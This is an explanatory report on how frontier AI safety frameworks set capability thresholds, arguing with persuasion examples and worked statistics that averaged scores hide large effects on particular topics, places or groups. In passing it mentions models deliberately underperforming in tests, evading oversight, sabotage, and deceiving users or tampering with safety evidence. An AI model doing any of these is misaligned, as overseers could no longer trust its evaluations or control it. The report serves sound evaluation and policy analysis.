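# Setting AI capability thresholds when a model's effects vary by topic, domain and group

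## What capability thresholds are and how an average can mislead them

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. The ability might be helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or changing what people believe. Developers test new models for these abilities and compare the results with the threshold, which helps them decide whether to release a model as it is or strengthen its safeguards first. The result is often a single average score, which can be low even when the model has a large effect on one subject, in one country or on one kind of person. A developer who checks only the average will miss that effect.

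### Frameworks, thresholds and decisions

Developers set out their thresholds in documents called frontier safety frameworks or frontier safety policies, where "frontier" refers to the most advanced current models. The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023. Its survey of published examples, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), describes them as protocols for keeping the risks of these models at an acceptable level. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies, nine of which included capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to define measurable risk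 tiers in terms of capabilities.

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes limits a developer could set on computing power, risk or capabilities. A limit on computing power is easy to check, but a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. A limit on risk, such as the probability of a given number of deaths, is closest to what people care about, but AI developers have almost none of the data on past failures that lets aviation regulators set one. A limit on capabilities is a compromise, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and are a better indicator of danger than computing power. They are still only a proxy, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that a capability threshold alone may not account for how and where people will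 use the system.

A threshold works as an "if-then" rule: if a model reaches a given level, the developer takes a given action. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main capability thresholds "critical capability levels". The company also sets alert thresholds at lower results, to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Staff run "early warning evaluations", which are tests aimed at particular harm scenarios. If the results, together with expert opinion and other evidence, reach the alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards, but it may also involve moving the alert threshold if the company judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level.

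A developer combines the results of thousands of conversations or task attempts into a score and compares it with a threshold, and people then judge what the score means. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and the Frontier Model Forum lists how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold among its open questions. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that companies often rely on internal tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. Outsiders may see the score, or only a statement that it was low enough, but not the separate results that went into it.

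### How a persuasion experiment produces a score

Persuasion is a useful example of how a score is produced, because the unit is simple. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used a typical design with adults in the United Kingdom. Participants were each randomly assigned one political issue, meaning one specific question, such as whether to raise the inheritance tax threshold. They rated their agreement with statements about it on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then had a conversation of two to ten turns with a language model instructed to argue for a particular position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the same statements again.

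The comparison condition is what people who do not use the model get instead. The average effect is the difference in mean outcome between people exposed to the model and people in the comparison condition. If mean agreement on a 0 to 100 scale ends at 59 in the first group and 52 in the second, the average effect is 7 percentage points (pp), where one point is one step on the scale. This means that agreement ended up 7 points higher, on average, than it would have without the model, not that 7% of people changed their minds.

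Random assignment is what justifies the words "than it would have". Each participant has two possible final attitudes: Y(1), the one they would report after talking to the model, and Y(0), the one they would report in the comparison condition. The average effect is

E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where E stands for the mean over everybody. No experimenter can observe both values for the same person at the same time. But if chance alone decides who talks to the model, the two groups are alike apart from random differences, and the gap between their means estimates the average effect without bias. Hackenburg and colleagues also adjust for the attitude each participant started with, which makes the estimate more precise.

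The size of an effect depends on the comparison condition as well as on the model. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the comparison group turned over static information cards chosen to favour one side, just as the model was told to favour one side. An effect of 5 percentage points (pp) in that design is what the conversation adds to some slanted reading. An effect of the same size over no persuasion at all is probably less impressive, though a summary would report both as "5 pp". The study also recorded whether participants would commit to an action in principle and then commit money to it, so one experiment can yield several scores.

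Thresholds for other dangers have the same problem. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises frameworks that compare a new model with existing AI systems rather than with what people can do without AI. Under such frameworks, each new model may appear to add only a little danger while the total keeps growing.

### Two models with the same average

Take two imaginary models and test each on ten issues, with enough participants that chance plays no part.

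| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on each of issues 1 to 8 | 7 pp | 2 pp |
| Effect on each of issues 9 and 10 | 7 pp | 27 pp |
| Average effect over the ten issues | 7 pp | 7 pp |
| Standard deviation of the effects across issues | 0 pp | 10 pp |

Model B's average is (8 × 2 + 2 × 27) / 10 = 7 pp. Suppose the developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model with an average effect of 10 pp or more. Both models average 7 pp, so neither would trigger the safeguards. Yet model B shifts opinion on issue 9 nearly four times as much as model A does. If next month's referendum is on issue 9, model B's small effects on eight other issues do little to reduce the risk.

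The two models differ in heterogeneity, which is how much a model's true effect varies between issues, domains, places or groups of people. The last row of the table measures it as the standard deviation of the true effects across issues, which statisticians usually write as τ (tau). Model A's τ is zero, and model B's is larger than its average effect.

When a model's effects vary by issue, its average also depends on which issues are tested. If a test leaves out five of the eight issues on which model B is weak, the model's average over the remaining five is (3 × 2 + 2 × 27) / 5 = 12 pp, so it now fails, although the model itself has not changed. On issues 1 to 8 alone, it scores 2 pp. Model A scores 7 pp on any selection of issues. *Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) makes the general point that an average effect "depends on who is being averaged over", and the same applies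 to issues.

Gelman and his co-authors drew sets of four graphs that show different patterns of effects with the same average. In one graph every unit has the same effect, as with model A. In another most units have no effect and a few have a very large one, which is close to model B. A third has large effects in both directions, so the average hides both harm and benefit. Within a single issue, too, an average of 7 pp could mean that everybody moved 7 pp, or that one person in ten moved 70 pp and the rest did not move. Gelman and his co-authors give the example of a hypothetical drug that raises survival by 25 percentage points. It might save 250 of every 1,000 patients and do nothing for the others, or save 350 and kill 100.

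Reporting the average still makes sense. A randomised experiment estimates it directly, and with far fewer participants than the alternatives require. Gelman calculates that, under some reasonable assumptions, estimating how an effect differs between groups takes 16 times as many people as estimating the effect itself.

### Issues, domains, places and people

A model's effect can vary in at least four ways that matter for a threshold. It can vary between issues in the same area. For example, a model might change people's views a lot on inheritance tax but hardly at all on capital punishment. It can also vary between domains, which are broad areas of use or harm such as finance, health, public policy or biology. Comparisons between domains are harder to interpret because the outcome being measured usually changes along with the subject. Agreeing with a statement about public transport and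 investing money are different kinds of response, even if a researcher records both on a scale of 0 to 100.

Effects can also vary between settings, such as countries, which is why Akbulut and colleagues ran their studies in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The circumstances of the conversation matter too, since a paid volunteer must finish a chat that someone else could close. Finally, effects can vary between people. A subgroup is a set of people who share a trait that may change how the model affects them. Its average effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], where X is the trait and x its value. *Causal Inference* (2025) uses the usual name for this quantity, the conditional average treatment effect. In persuasion, the trait might be age or prior opinion. In cybersecurity, it might be skill, and a test with novices could say little about how much an expert attacker would gain.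 The effect can also be positive for one subgroup and negative for another. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that helps inexperienced programmers a great deal but slows experts down.

Social scientists use a similar list to judge whether a finding will hold beyond the original study. *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) divides the problem into populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. People fit under populations and places under contexts, but a change of issue falls under two categories because it alters both the treatment (the model makes different arguments) and the outcome (the researcher asks about a different attitude). Gelman and colleagues would add time, since an effect measured this year may not hold next year.

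These kinds of variation are hard to separate in practice. If the participants in one country are younger than those in another, a difference between the countries may really be a difference between age groups. A developer might need to run more tests abroad if the difference is due to country, or to protect young users everywhere if it is due to age.

### Chance differences and the two errors

Experiments have limited numbers of participants, so measured effects differ between issues even when the true effects do not. Model A, for example, has a true effect of exactly 7 pp on every issue. Suppose that for each issue 200 people talk to the model and 200 do not, and that attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points. Each issue's estimate will then miss the truth by a typical amount, the standard error, of 25 × √(2/200) = 2.5 pp. The highest of the ten estimates will on average be near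 11 pp, and in about seven experiments out of ten at least one estimate will exceed 10 pp. If the experiment were repeated, a different issue would probably come top. Chance can also hide a real effect. An issue with a true effect of 12 pp will be estimated at less than 10 pp about one time in five. A list of results does not show how much of the spread is due to chance, but statistical methods can estimate it.

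A developer can therefore miss a dangerous case behind a mild average, as happens with model B, or raise an alarm over a case that stands out by chance, as can easily happen with model A. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) presents the if-then rule as a way to avoid both spending on safeguards too early and delaying their use, which are roughly the results of a false alarm and a miss, respectively.

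Reducing one error tends to increase the other. A rule that fails any model whose highest measured effect exceeds 10 pp will correctly fail model B, but with 200 people in each group it will also fail harmless model A about seven times in ten. With 2,000 people in each group, it would almost never fail model A, but the experiment would need 40,000 participants instead of 4,000 and would still cover only ten issues.

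## What current safety frameworks say about topics, places and people

Model B in the earlier example should trigger stronger safeguards if its developer promised to limit the effect on any issue close to a vote, but not if the promise covers only the average effect. A framework's promise depends on which domains have thresholds, which contexts and people those thresholds cover, what comparison the developer uses and how the developer turns test results into a decision. By late 2026 developers had settled several of these points for biological weapons, but very few for persuasion.

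### Which dangers have thresholds

Google DeepMind's framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) all set thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, automated research and AI systems that could carry out sabotage, but has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

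Of the four companies, only Google DeepMind has a threshold for persuasion. Under version 3.1 of its framework, published in April 2026, a model reaches "harmful manipulation level 1" if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company does not name the contexts or say how large the change must be. It describes the level as exploratory and says the definition may change substantially, because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage.

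OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used to include a persuasion threshold. In the first version, a model reached the highest level if its content was persuasive enough to "convince almost anyone" to take action, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. On 15 April 2025, OpenAI announced a new version and said it would handle persuasion outside the framework. It still linked to that version in *Path to Astra* in September 2026, although it had promised further changes a few weeks earlier in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

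Under the 2025 version, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria:

- there is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm;
- tests can measure the capability;
- the harm would be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with existing tools and no frontier AI;
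- the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI states that persuasion does not fit these criteria. It cites its definition of severe harm but does not address each criterion. A manipulated election could do great damage without meeting that definition. OpenAI also argues that many persuasion risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It now relies on its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as influence operations. It continues to study how persuasive its models are, but the framework does not require it to strengthen safeguards in response to any result.

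Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal of persuasion. Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not even made it a "Research Category", the company's term for capabilities it studies but does not yet track. He accepted that society has to provide much of the response, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

New laws have since brought manipulation back into company frameworks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers it, and METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might comply. METR drew mainly on the Code and wrote the example for a hypothetical company, so it does not commit any real developer to anything. The published file sets the August and November 2025 drafts side by side. In the example, a developer always assesses four risks: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological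 and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines tiers of capability, including at least one beyond what its models can do today, and describes the safeguards for each tier. METR notes that the Code does not specify where the tiers should be set.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets the Code and California's law. The framework has three tiers for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Microsoft added manipulation to the capabilities it tracks in February 2026, in an update that followed the same Code and new American state laws. It has not set a threshold either, and is still researching how to test for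 manipulation and how much risk to accept.

OpenAI's preference for monitoring has some merit when effects vary by topic, because monitoring covers the subjects people actually discuss with a model, whereas a test covers only those its designers thought to include. But monitoring can catch a problem only after people have been exposed to it. It also lacks a comparison condition, so a company may find a network of accounts spreading propaganda but not learn whether the propaganda changed anyone's mind.

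Anthropic has no persuasion threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions manipulation in connection with AI systems that might deceive their own users or tamper with safety evidence. The company says its usage policy and societal impacts research address concerns other than catastrophic risk, and it will use separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond the scaling policy.

### Contexts and countries

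Google DeepMind's wording allows testers to draw different conclusions from the same results. If the identified contexts include a referendum on issue 9, model B's effect of 27 pp there looks like a substantial change. If the context is politics in general and the testers average over all ten issues, they get 7 pp and may conclude that the model is below the level. "Systematically" could mean that the effect recurs from one conversation to the next, as model B's might, or that it holds across issues, as model B's does not. Because the definition refers to beliefs and behaviour together, a model that changed opinions without changing what anyone did might not qualify.

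The expected-harm part of the definition gives some support to looking at contexts separately. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's probability multiplied by its size. One dangerous context can make this total severe even if the model has no effect anywhere else, so a model could meet the definition even though its average effect across many contexts is low.

Google DeepMind has to choose contexts whenever it tests a model for manipulation, as it did with Gemini 3 Pro. The company reports that it has developed specific scenarios for each of its risk domains, but the framework does not list them. This includes biology, where a model reaches the threshold if it gives people with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios", leading to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. A reference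 scenario is, in effect, a standard attack, with a particular kind of attacker and weapon, that testers can use to measure uplift. Keeping the details secret is reasonable for biology, because they might help a real attacker. It is harder to see how it would cause harm to state that the high-stakes contexts for manipulation include, for example, elections or medical decisions.

OpenAI is more specific in its second framework, which mentions influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. These are only examples, but all are political, and none resembles a model persuading people to make ruinous investments or forgo medical treatment.

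A threshold that covers several domains may be tested in only one. Anthropic's threshold for automated research applies to fields in which fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, the company tests only AI research. It says that AI systems are probably strongest in this field, that the field is easier to assess than the others, and that faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers. These are good reasons to start with AI research, but if AI systems turned out to be stronger in another field, such as robotics, a model could cross the threshold there without the tests detecting it.

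None of the four companies' thresholds mentions a country or a language. Microsoft says its framework covers risks that come from a model's capabilities, while a broader governance programme handles "more culturally contextual risks", along with laws and norms that differ between regions. This division suits biology fairly well, since a country's laws don't change how a pathogen behaves, but it suits persuasion less well. Microsoft notes that persuasion risks often stem from particular deployments and interactions, which suggests that manipulation belongs partly in the framework and partly in the broader programme.

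### The people using the model and the people it affects

When developers set thresholds for biological weapons, they consider the model's users, whom they describe in some detail. The table below compares one threshold from each company.

| Company | Who gets help | What they could then do | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale in a reference scenario | No generative AI |
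| OpenAI ("High") | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic (non-novel weapons) | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Microsoft ("High") | Medium-skilled people, or experts | A known threat for medium-skilled people, a novel one for experts | Tools and information available now, including AI models that anyone can download |

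Microsoft's "High" level takes differences between people into account. A model reaches it by giving meaningful help either to experts who want to develop a new threat or to less skilled people who want to produce a known one. Meaningful help to one group is enough, whereas a test that averaged over both could miss a large benefit to one of them. Anthropic similarly has a second weapons threshold for well-resourced teams, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. A model reaches it if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit.

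For persuasion, the people who matter most are those the model talks to, who may have no wish to cause harm. Google DeepMind's manipulation level does not specify any group of them. OpenAI's old phrase "almost anyone" did refer to the people being persuaded, but it set a very demanding standard. A model that could convince one person in five to act would fall far below it, even if most of those people were teenagers or in financial trouble.

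The definition in METR's example refers to "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". A small average effect on millions of voters might decide a close election. A large effect on one central banker might matter as much, but a survey of the general public would be unlikely to reveal it. The definition also mentions personalised targeting, which works because people differ, but it does not say which groups a developer should test.

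### What developers compare a model with

The comparisons in the table also affect whether a threshold changes over time. Microsoft considers what a model adds to the tools already available, so its standard moves each time somebody releases a better model. Critics found the same weakness in cyber frameworks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoid this problem when deciding whether a model has reached a threshold, because they use fixed comparisons.

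Google DeepMind and OpenAI also consider other companies' models when deciding how to respond to a model that reaches a capability threshold. Google DeepMind considers whether equally capable models with weaker safeguards are already public, because releasing its own would then probably add little risk. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

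Google DeepMind measures additional harm against a world without generative AI. That world still contains campaign leaflets, salespeople and television, so anyone testing persuasion has to choose what the comparison group gets.

### From test results to a decision

For Google DeepMind's alert thresholds to give enough warning, each must sit below the critical level by at least the improvement expected before the next assessment. For example, a company that set its critical level at an average effect of 20 pp and expected models to gain up to 6 pp between assessments would need an alert threshold of 14 pp or lower. If models were improving twice as fast on health questions as on average, that gap would be too small for health. Google DeepMind says it may adjust alert thresholds or test more often if progress speeds up, but it does not publish the thresholds in its framework.

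The April 2026 version also introduced "Tracked Capability Levels". Unlike alert thresholds, these cover harm that Google DeepMind calls significant but not severe. There is one for CBRN weapons and one for models that could evade basic oversight and undermine human control. The company may add others, but manipulation has none so far. If a model could do significant damage through manipulation in one region without reaching a severe scale overall, no level in the framework would apply.

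OpenAI uses automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance to show that a model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, which can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or work by outside experts. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI's framework does not give the scores or explain how to combine conflicting results.

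Some developers set numerical thresholds. Anthropic considers its research threshold met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In METR's example for cyberattacks, a model reaches the tier if it can solve, "with 50% reliability", challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. But numerical thresholds can also hide variation. A model could score 50% by solving every challenge half the time, or by always solving half of them and never solving the rest. The second model would be much more dangerous to any organisation whose defences resemble the challenges it always solves.

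Variation can also affect whether a model is tested thoroughly. Microsoft first screens models for general abilities, such as reasoning, planning and software engineering, and closely examines only those that score highly. Persuasion is not one of these abilities, and the company deliberately leaves out benchmarks for specific applications, such as predicting financial markets. A model that has ordinary reasoning scores but is unusually good at selling investments might therefore never be examined closely, though Microsoft plans to screen for dangerous capabilities more directly as tests improve. Google DeepMind relies partly on general benchmarks to decide whether an updated model needs a full assessment, although it may also run shorter versions of its danger tests.

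Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow subject, raises the same problem. According to Fortune, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. OpenAI says a model fine-tuned from one below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. That may hold for most fine-tuning, but a campaign could fine-tune a model to be more persuasive on a single issue.

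### Expert judgement and fixed numbers

All four companies leave the final decision to people rather than to a score. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because they are flexible enough for different models and contexts while the science is young. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so it prefers to require a strong argument that the model is safe. OpenAI also judges how good the tests were. It treats any single set of results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. It is also studying whether models might deliberately perform badly in tests, which would make a fixed pass mark of little use.

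Judgement can make a company act sooner as well. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and it extended its monitoring. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had met the threshold. OpenAI could act on a suspicion because it had already defined "Critical" for cybersecurity. It has no such definition for persuasion, so it is unclear what evidence would make it take similar precautions.

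Critics object that loosely worded commitments are hard to enforce. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the framework "underspecified" and not much of a commitment, because its sections on safeguards generally do not state how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. Anthropic similarly acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate.

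Unnamed contexts make outside checking harder still. If a company reports that a model is below its manipulation threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether it tested the model on vaccination, bank runs or neither. Nor can they tell whether it chose the contexts before or after seeing the results. The case for expert judgement does not really explain this omission, since a company could publish its contexts in advance and still let experts decide what the results mean. For persuasion, the frameworks leave most of these choices open:

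| Framework | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | A manipulation threshold; comparison with a world without generative AI | The contexts, the people affected, the size of effect and how to combine results |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thresholds for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Any persuasion threshold |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Manipulation as a risk, with political examples | Any manipulation tier |
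| Anthropic, July 2026 | Thresholds for weapons, sabotage and automated research | Any persuasion threshold |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Manipulation as a tracked capability | The manipulation threshold; differences between cultures and regions |
| METR's example based on the EU Code, November 2025 | Manipulation as a risk to assess, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers | Where the developer places its tiers and which groups it tests |

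## Choosing between the average, the strongest topic and the weakest step

None of the four companies' frameworks explains how to combine a model's persuasion results on different topics into one number. The method matters a lot for model B in the earlier example, which averages 7 pp over ten issues but reaches 27 pp on two of them. The right number depends on the harm pathway, the sequence of events by which a capability would lead to harm.

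### Working backwards from the harm

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that developers start with a risk threshold, such as a limit on how much an AI system may raise the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Developers then map the pathways from capabilities to harm and estimate the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That estimate helps them set the capability threshold. The paper still recommends that developers rely mainly on capability thresholds for their decisions, but it warns that those who skip the risk calculation may unintentionally accept much more risk from one capability than from another.

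In 2024, they found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause harm and paid less attention to how likely the harm was. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes much the same criticism.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules for how individual contributions to a public good combine into one result. The usual assumption is that contributions add up. Under a "weakest-link" rule, the smallest contribution decides the result, and under a "best-shot" rule, the largest does. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the rules with a city's defences. The city's safety may depend on the total work its builders put into a wall, on the wall's lowest point or, if there are several walls, on the highest one. Harm from AI can likewise add up over millions of ordinary conversations, depend on the one topic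 an attacker chooses, or depend on the hardest step of a long task.

### Harm spread over everyday use

Suppose millions of people consult a chatbot about money, health and politics, and it nudges them towards worse decisions without anyone intending it to. The total harm is

H = Σ n_k s_k f(θ_k).

Here k is an issue, and Σ means the sum over all issues. The number of people who discuss issue k with the model is n_k, and the model's true effect on that issue, in percentage points, is θ_k (theta). The function f converts an effect into the expected number of harmful outcomes, such as bad investments, per person. The severity s_k is how much harm each outcome does.

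If every issue has the same exposure and severity, and harm rises in proportion to the effect, H is proportional to the plain average. A developer who relies on the plain average is making all three assumptions. Differences in exposure alone can change the average considerably. If half of all conversations concern the two issues on which model B is strong, its exposure-weighted average is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 27 = 14.5 pp. If only 2% do, it is 2.5 pp.

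Severity can depend on who suffers the harm as well as on the issue. Koessler and colleagues note that oil and gas facilities in the United States must meet stricter risk limits for vulnerable groups in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. An AI developer could similarly treat each combination of issue and group as a separate k, with a higher severity for children or seriously ill people.

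A developer can also use the formula to convert a risk threshold into a capability threshold. Suppose a million people will ask a model about a medical treatment, and each percentage point of effect leads one person in a thousand to refuse treatment they need. If the developer sets a limit of 5,000 refusals, the model's effect must not exceed 5 percentage points, because 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 5 = 5,000. If ten million people will ask, the effect must not exceed 0.5 percentage points. Using the same percentage-point threshold for every subject would therefore allow much more harm in some subjects than in others.

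In practice, n_k and f are both hard to estimate. Participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues talked to the model for nine minutes on average, and most went well beyond the two turns required for payment. But the survey was paid, and the researchers say it is unclear whether people would choose to have such demanding political discussions elsewhere, which they call a "critical bottleneck" for persuasion in the real world. The effects also fade. Participants retained 36% to 42% of the initial change a month after talking to GPT-4o, so an effect of 10 pp measured today might be about 4 pp by a vote next month.

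Changing people's attitudes may not change their behaviour either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports two studies in which conversations with AI had sizable effects on behaviour, including raising the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. The first study compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and the second compared eight persuasion strategies. The effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, so the versions that changed opinions most did not generally produce the most action. If a harm depends on people acting, developers should measure behaviour, because attitude scores may rank models in the wrong order.

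### When harm does not rise in proportion

Harm often grows faster or slower than the effect. In a close vote, a shift may not matter until it is large enough to change the winner. In a bank run, persuading the first few thousand customers to withdraw their money may cause most of the damage. In such cases the function f is curved, and the harm at the average effect differs from the average harm. The table shows this for the two imaginary models, with equal exposure and severity on all ten issues. The units of harm are arbitrary, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

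| How harm grows | Harm at the average effect of 7 pp | Model A's average harm | Model B's average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion, f(θ) = θ | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Faster, f(θ) = θ² | 49 | 49 | 149 |
| Slower, f(θ) = √θ | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

In the second row, model B does three times as much harm as model A despite having the same average effect. When harm grows with the square of the effect, average harm equals the square of the average effect plus the square of the between-issue spread τ, which for model B is 7² + 10² = 149. For other smooth curves, a useful approximation is

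average harm ≈ f(θ̄) + ½ f″(θ̄) τ²,

where θ̄ is the average effect and f″ measures how sharply the curve bends upwards. If f is a straight line, f″ is zero and the spread makes no difference. If the curve bends downwards, as in the last row, f″ is negative and a model with uneven effects does less harm than a uniform one.

The approximation fails if harm jumps at some effect size. Suppose an effect below 10 pp does no harm and any effect above 10 pp changes the result of a vote. The harm at model B's average effect is then zero, yet the model would change the result on two issues out of ten. A developer can avoid this mistake by estimating the harm for each issue before averaging, but only if it has kept the results for each issue as well as the overall score.

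### An attacker who chooses the topic

A government that wants to stir up unrest in another country has no reason to divide its effort evenly between issues. Let λ_k (lambda) be the share of its effort that it spends on issue k, so that the shares add up to 1. Its average effect is Σ λ_k θ_k. A weighted average can never exceed the largest number in it, so the attacker does best by putting everything into the strongest issue and achieves

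max_k θ_k,

the highest effect on any issue. For model B this is 27 pp. The other eight issues offer no protection, because the attacker never raises them.

Machine-learning researchers use the same reasoning to test whether a system works for everyone. They calculate its accuracy separately for each group in the data and report the lowest figure, known as worst-group accuracy. For a dangerous capability, the worst case is the highest score rather than the lowest. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) gives the mathematical argument that the worst possible mixture of groups consists entirely of the group with the largest errors. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) explains that worst-group accuracy indicates how a system will perform if its use is heavily skewed towards the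 hardest group. An attacker who picks the topic creates this skew deliberately.

A model's accuracy on its worst group can be far below its average accuracy. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), standard training produced models with moderate average accuracy that got almost everything wrong for some minority groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) found that training to improve the worst group, with stronger safeguards against overfitting, raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points while average accuracy stayed high. Both studies tested ordinary prediction tasks, such as classifying images, so they show that averages can hide failures but don't measure how often a persuasive model is unusually strong on particular topics.

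An attacker also has to find the strong topics, which researchers have already done. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of whether warnings make chatbots less persuasive, used the results of Hackenburg and colleagues to choose 60 British policy positions on which persuasion was known to work. Their estimated effects ranged from 10.1 to 21.3 pp, compared with an average of 9.4 pp in the original study. An attacker could use the same public results, and a well-funded campaign could run its own trials.

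Still, an attacker may not find the strongest issue, or may have no use for it. A high quantile allows for this. The 90th percentile, for example, is the effect that a model exceeds on one issue in ten. Someone who tried ten issues at random would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one above it (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A developer could also average over the strongest part of the list. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) takes a similar approach to train systems that do well on the worst-off subpopulation of a given size. For model B, the average over the strongest fifth of issues is 27 pp, and over the strongest half it is 12 pp. Averaging over a larger share reduces the influence of a single odd result, but also dilutes a real danger on one issue.

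### A task that needs every step

Many attacks require a series of steps that must all succeed. Suppose that a task has five steps and that people using a model succeed at the first four with probability 0.9 each but at the last with probability only 0.1. Their average success rate is (4 × 0.9 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.74, which looks high. If success at one step is independent of success at the others, the probability of completing the whole task is

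P = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.07.

They fail about 93 times in 100. The average misleads here because strength at one step cannot make up for weakness at another. The table shows that the average is also a poor guide to progress.

| | Steps 1 to 4 | Step 5 | Average | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Improved at steps 1 to 4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
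| Improved at step 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.33 |

Both improved models average 0.82, but one is more than three times as likely as the other to get an attacker to the end.

Nobody can complete the whole task more often than they complete its hardest step, so the lowest success rate, min_j p_j, is an upper limit on P whether or not the steps are independent. In the example, the limit is 0.1 and assuming independence gives 0.07, so the assumption makes little difference. It makes much more difference when the steps are equally hard. Five independent steps, each with a success rate of 0.5, give a 3% chance of completing the task, but if the same attempts succeed at every step, the chance is 50%.

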